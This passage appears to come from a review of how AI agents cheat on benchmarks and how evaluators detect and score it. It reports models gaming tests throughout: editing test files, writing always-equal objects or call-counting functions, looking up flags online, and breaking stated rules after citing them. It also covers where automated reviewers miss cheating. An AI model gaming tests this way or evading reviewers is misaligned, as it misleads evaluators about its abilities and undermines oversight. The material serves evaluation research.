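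Most published cheating rates come from transcript review, in which a person or a model reads each transcript for signs of cheating. Hamin and Edelman's group at NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had too many old transcripts to read by hand, so it used language models. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, each reviewer model receives:

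- a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count
- the full transcript, including tool calls and their results
- the run's score and the intended solution to the task

Three different models review each transcript. Each returns the kinds of cheating it found, its confidence in each from 1 to 10, its reasons, and the numbers of the relevant messages. The tool reports a case if the models' average confidence is at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

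Giving reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable. Without it, they had mistaken honest discoveries in cybersecurity challenges for cheating, because the hidden flag can be almost anywhere. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, because people can remove false alarms but can't recover missed cases.

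The reviewers found reward hacking as well as solutions copied from the internet. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o had to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular vulnerability. Instead, it overwhelmed the server with endless random data. Such tricks solved the task in 4.8% of runs on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. Failed attempts to cheat were far more common. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, all 14 models tried at least once to guess the flag, and none succeeded.

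Transcripts also reveal problems other than cheating. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times across nine benchmarks and used a language model to analyse the logs from four of the benchmarks. They found agents looking up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face and agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. They also found the leaked examples that led them to exclude one τ-bench agent, but only after paying for its runs. Reading a few transcripts before the full evaluation might have saved that money.

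Some evidence of cheating is easier to see across many transcripts. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, presents Meerkat, which groups similar transcripts and has an agent search the groups. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Meerkat found that the top-ranked scaffold loaded a file containing the expected answers to at least two tasks, a case of cheating by the developer rather than the model. Stein and colleagues replaced the result of every run that mentioned the file with that of the next-best submission using the same model. The score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, which would put the scaffold in 14th place. This drop may overstate the effect of the cheating, because 110 of the 364 passing runs mentioned the file but only nine were confirmed cases.

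### Three estimates for Cybench

CAISI and Stein and colleagues both audited runs on Cybench. So did Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, for the security company Dreadnode. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than 100:

| Audit | Cheated runs found | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 4 | All runs | 0.3% |
| Stein and colleagues | 16 | 464 successful runs | 3.4% |
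| Kouremetis and colleagues | 78 | 210 successful runs | 37.1% |

The denominators explain only a small part of the difference. Kouremetis and colleagues ran 22 models on 23 tasks of medium difficulty, so the 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of all 506 runs, still about 50 times CAISI's rate. Among successful runs, their cheating rate is 11 times that of Stein and colleagues.

The models were also different. CAISI caught only o3 and GPT-5, two of the newest models it tested, solving challenges with answers from the internet. The only model tested by both CAISI and Kouremetis and colleagues was the older DeepSeek-R1-0528, and neither group caught it cheating successfully. But it solved at most one of the 23 tasks under any of Dreadnode's prompts, so it had few successes that could have involved cheating.

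Easier access to the internet probably matters a lot. CAISI's agents could reach the web only by writing commands or Python code, while Dreadnode's had a search tool and could fetch pages directly. Of the 167 runs in which Dreadnode's agents cheated or tried to, 161 involved the web.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may already have told models not to cheat. This can't explain the gap with CAISI, because CAISI says its Cybench prompt didn't forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs either.

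The three audits also counted different things. CAISI's 0.3% is a lower bound and covers only runs in which cheating produced the solution. Kouremetis and colleagues count a passing run as cheated if it contains any sign of cheating, such as a web search that names the competition, even if the search found nothing useful.

Data from Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that many of the cheated runs would have passed without cheating. When they repeated the tasks with an instruction not to cheat, cheated passes fell from 75 to 30 across the 21 models with valid results in both conditions, but total passes fell only from 205 to 204. With a harsher instruction, the pass rate across all 22 models fell by 5 points, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues attribute a 15-point gap in the original scores entirely to cheating. As in Cursor's audit, cheating probably raised the scores by less than the share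 of cheated runs suggests.

No audit varied the models, the web tools and the definition one at a time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributes.

### Planting shortcuts

Evaluators can rely less on a reviewer's judgment if they design tasks in which cheating leaves a clear sign. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench and changes the tests to contradict the instructions. In one task, the model must write a function that counts certain integers, and the altered test expects 3 for an input whose correct answer is 2. Other tasks keep the original test and add a second one that contradicts it.

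The model can read and edit the tests and gets up to ten attempts. It is told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. A model that follows these instructions should therefore score zero. To check the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and his co-authors ran the official fix and an empty patch against the altered tests, and removed any task that either could pass.

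GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered value. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote an object that compared as equal to anything, or a function that counted its calls so it could return two different answers for the same input.

A pass is very strong evidence of cheating, though not quite proof. The models still passed a few tasks when they couldn't see the tests, mostly with code that seemed to allow for unexpected inputs. A programmer might also suspect that the description was out of date and the test was right, although the instructions gave priority to the description.

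*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants shortcuts in tasks that models can complete honestly. The models play text games such as Wordle and Battleship with access to a simulated file system. Depending on the game, the file system contains a hidden solution, source code with an exploitable bug, the opponent's instructions, or a file that can insert text into what the opponent sees. The software records a hack whenever the model uses one of these, so nobody has to interpret a transcript.

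The hack rate, meaning the share of three-game series with at least one hack, averaged 17.2% across 12 models, from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate varied a lot by shortcut. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of series but tried to influence the opponent in only 5.7%. An average over a different set of shortcuts could easily rank the models differently.

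Roth and colleagues also tested some of these models on harder versions of three games, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and most models hacked more. Models that kept their memory over ten games of Wordle often needed several games to find the hidden solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Results from single short runs may therefore understate how often a long-running agent cheats.

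The software can detect only the hacks that Roth and colleagues planted. It also records opening the solution file as a hack, even if the model was only looking around.

### Testing the reviewers

Planted tests also produce transcripts with known labels, which evaluators can use to test automated reviewers. On transcripts from ImpossibleBench, language models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating in LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% in the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

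METR (2025) built a larger collection, MALT, with 10,919 transcripts from 21 models. When METR set the best reviewers to wrongly flag 5% of the transcripts without cheating, they caught 80% to 90% of those with cheating. Seeing the model's reasoning made little difference to how well reviewers detected reward hacking, probably because the hack is usually visible in the model's actions.

A false alarm rate of 5% is a serious problem when cheating is rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 85% of cheated runs, and 100 runs out of 10,000 are cheated. The reviewer correctly flags 85 cheated runs but also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 15% of its flags are correct. If a third of the runs are cheated, about 89% of its flags are correct.

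The share of flagged runs is therefore a poor estimate of the share of cheated runs. If *p* is the true share, the reviewer flags

*F* = 0.85*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = (*F* − 0.05) / 0.80. In the example with 100 cheated runs, the reviewer flags 5.8% of all runs, and the formula recovers the true 1%. But evaluators can use this correction only if they know the reviewer's error rates on their own benchmark, and the results from ImpossibleBench show how much those can change from one set of tasks to another.

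Stein and colleagues measured how the rarity of cheating affects its detection, using TRACE, a collection of coding transcripts with labelled reward hacks. They scored reviewers by average precision, which is 1 if a reviewer ranks every cheated transcript above every honest one. A reviewer based on GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.72 when one transcript in ten was cheated and 0.33 when one to five in a hundred were. On ImpossibleBench, the same change lowered its score only from 0.83 to 0.70, so some kinds of cheating remain fairly easy to spot even when they are rare.

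In Dreadnode's audit, the judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, often missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore added a program that searched every transcript for suspicious patterns, such as a competition's name in a web search. The judge re-evaluated each flagged case, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 22 models tested, and had the second-lowest cheating rate. The program and the human checks reduce the risk that its judgments were biased in its own favour, but a judge from outside the test would have been better.

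### Closing routes and stating rules

Evaluators can prevent some cheating by removing answers from the agent's environment, which is easy once someone notices they are there. CAISI discovered that agents had found the flag for one Cybench task in a configuration file.

Restricting internet access is harder because agents also use it legitimately, as they did at Poolside. In CAISI's runs, they mostly used it to install software, and on cybersecurity tasks they also consulted documentation and a public database of factored numbers. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline, but on cybersecurity tasks it allows software installation and access to a list of approved sites. Blocking a site can lower scores. CAISI's *Background* reports that performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI, which also evaluates models, blocked Hugging Face.

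The rules in the prompt have to match what the evaluators will enforce. CAISI had told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, but it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable, so agents that obeyed the rule were at a disadvantage. The new rule lets agents inspect the source code but forbids looking up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms from CAISI's reviewers.

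Kouremetis and colleagues tested how well such rules work. Their standard instruction told models to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. Their severe instruction listed prohibited actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating or an attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
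| Cheated passes | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Tasks solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

(The standard column covers 21 models, because Grok 4.20 stopped without acting on most tasks.)

The instructions were free to add and clearly helped. But eight models still had cheated passes under the severe instruction, and in seven runs a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. Runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which models searched their own environment for the flag rose from 15 to 20. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that some models switched methods, which is possible, but a rise of five runs is weak evidence.

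*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a shorter post, says that the instructions increased cheating in four models, but the full paper doesn't support treating this as a real effect. Each model attempted each task only once per instruction, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks in 23 by chance. The largest rise was in Gemini 3 Flash, which cheated on 16 tasks under the standard instruction, up from 7, but this rise isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The same model didn't cheat at all under the severe instruction.

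The severe instruction may have led some models to solve fewer tasks without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 tasks without cheating under the standard instruction but only 14 under the severe one, a larger drop than the four tasks expected from chance. This may be because the severe instruction prohibits reading flag files directly, which is often the last step of an honest attack on the target. But among 22 models, one drop of this size could still be luck.

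In other experiments, instructions also helped but didn't solve the problem. Roth and colleagues found that an explicit ban on hacking reduced it without eliminating it. With stricter instructions, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% on ImpossibleBench's contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench tasks. Making the test files read-only stopped models from editing them but not from writing code that treated the tests as special cases. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks.

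### Three ways to score a cheated run

Evaluators can count a cheated run as a failure, discard it, or count it as a success. The choice can change a result a lot. METR often summarises a model's ability as its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if cheated runs are discarded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

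A small invented example shows how the estimates can move so far apart. A model attempts ten tasks of each length, and all its cheated runs pass:

| Task length | Honest passes | Cheated passes | Failures | Success rate if cheating fails | If discarded | If it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| 16 hours | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 63% | 70% |
| 64 hours | 4 | 2 | 4 | 40% | 50% | 60% |

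The time horizon is 16 hours under the first rule and 64 under the second. Under the third, the model still passes more than half of the longest tasks, so its time horizon is above 64 hours and can be estimated only by extending the trend beyond the data. Because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a difference of 10 points at 64 hours multiplies the time horizon by four.

Claude Opus 4.8's results on Cybench show what each rule measures. When it wasn't told not to cheat, the model solved 8 of the 23 tasks honestly and cheated or tried to cheat on the other 15, 11 of which it passed.

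| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating fails | 8 / 23 | 35% |
| Cheated runs discarded | 8 / 8 | 100% |
| Cheating succeeds | 19 / 23 | 83% |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task honestly when a shortcut is available. It gives a lower bound on ability, because it treats every task on which the model cheated as one the model couldn't have solved. That assumption is badly wrong here, since Opus 4.8 solved 87% of the tasks without cheating when given the standard instruction.

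A score that leaves out cheated runs measures how well the model does when it does not cheat. This equals its ability only if those runs are typical of all its runs. If a model cheats more on difficult tasks, as Roth and colleagues found for most of the models they tested, the remaining runs include too many easy tasks and the score is too high. Opus 4.8's 100% comes from eight tasks and does not measure its performance on the other 15.

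If cheated runs count as successes, the score measures how often the agent passes by any means. A company may want to know this if its own agents will have the same access and be allowed to copy published solutions. But the score is a much weaker measure of what the model can do on a problem that nobody has solved, and it puts models that follow the rules at a disadvantage.

CAISI suggests discarding cheated runs when they are rare and having the scorer fail them automatically when they are common. When they are rare, the choice has little effect on an ordinary pass rate: if 1% of runs are cheated, discarding them and failing them give results at most one point apart. When cheating is common, failing those runs removes the advantage of breaking the rules, but the score then reflects both ability and willingness to follow the rules.

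Rerunning the cheated tasks with the shortcut closed gives a better estimate of ability than any of the three rules. Cursor's sealed test did this for SWE-bench Pro. If a second run is too expensive, evaluators can report how many runs in each group of tasks were honest passes, cheated passes, cheated failures and honest failures, so that readers can apply whichever rule fits their purpose.
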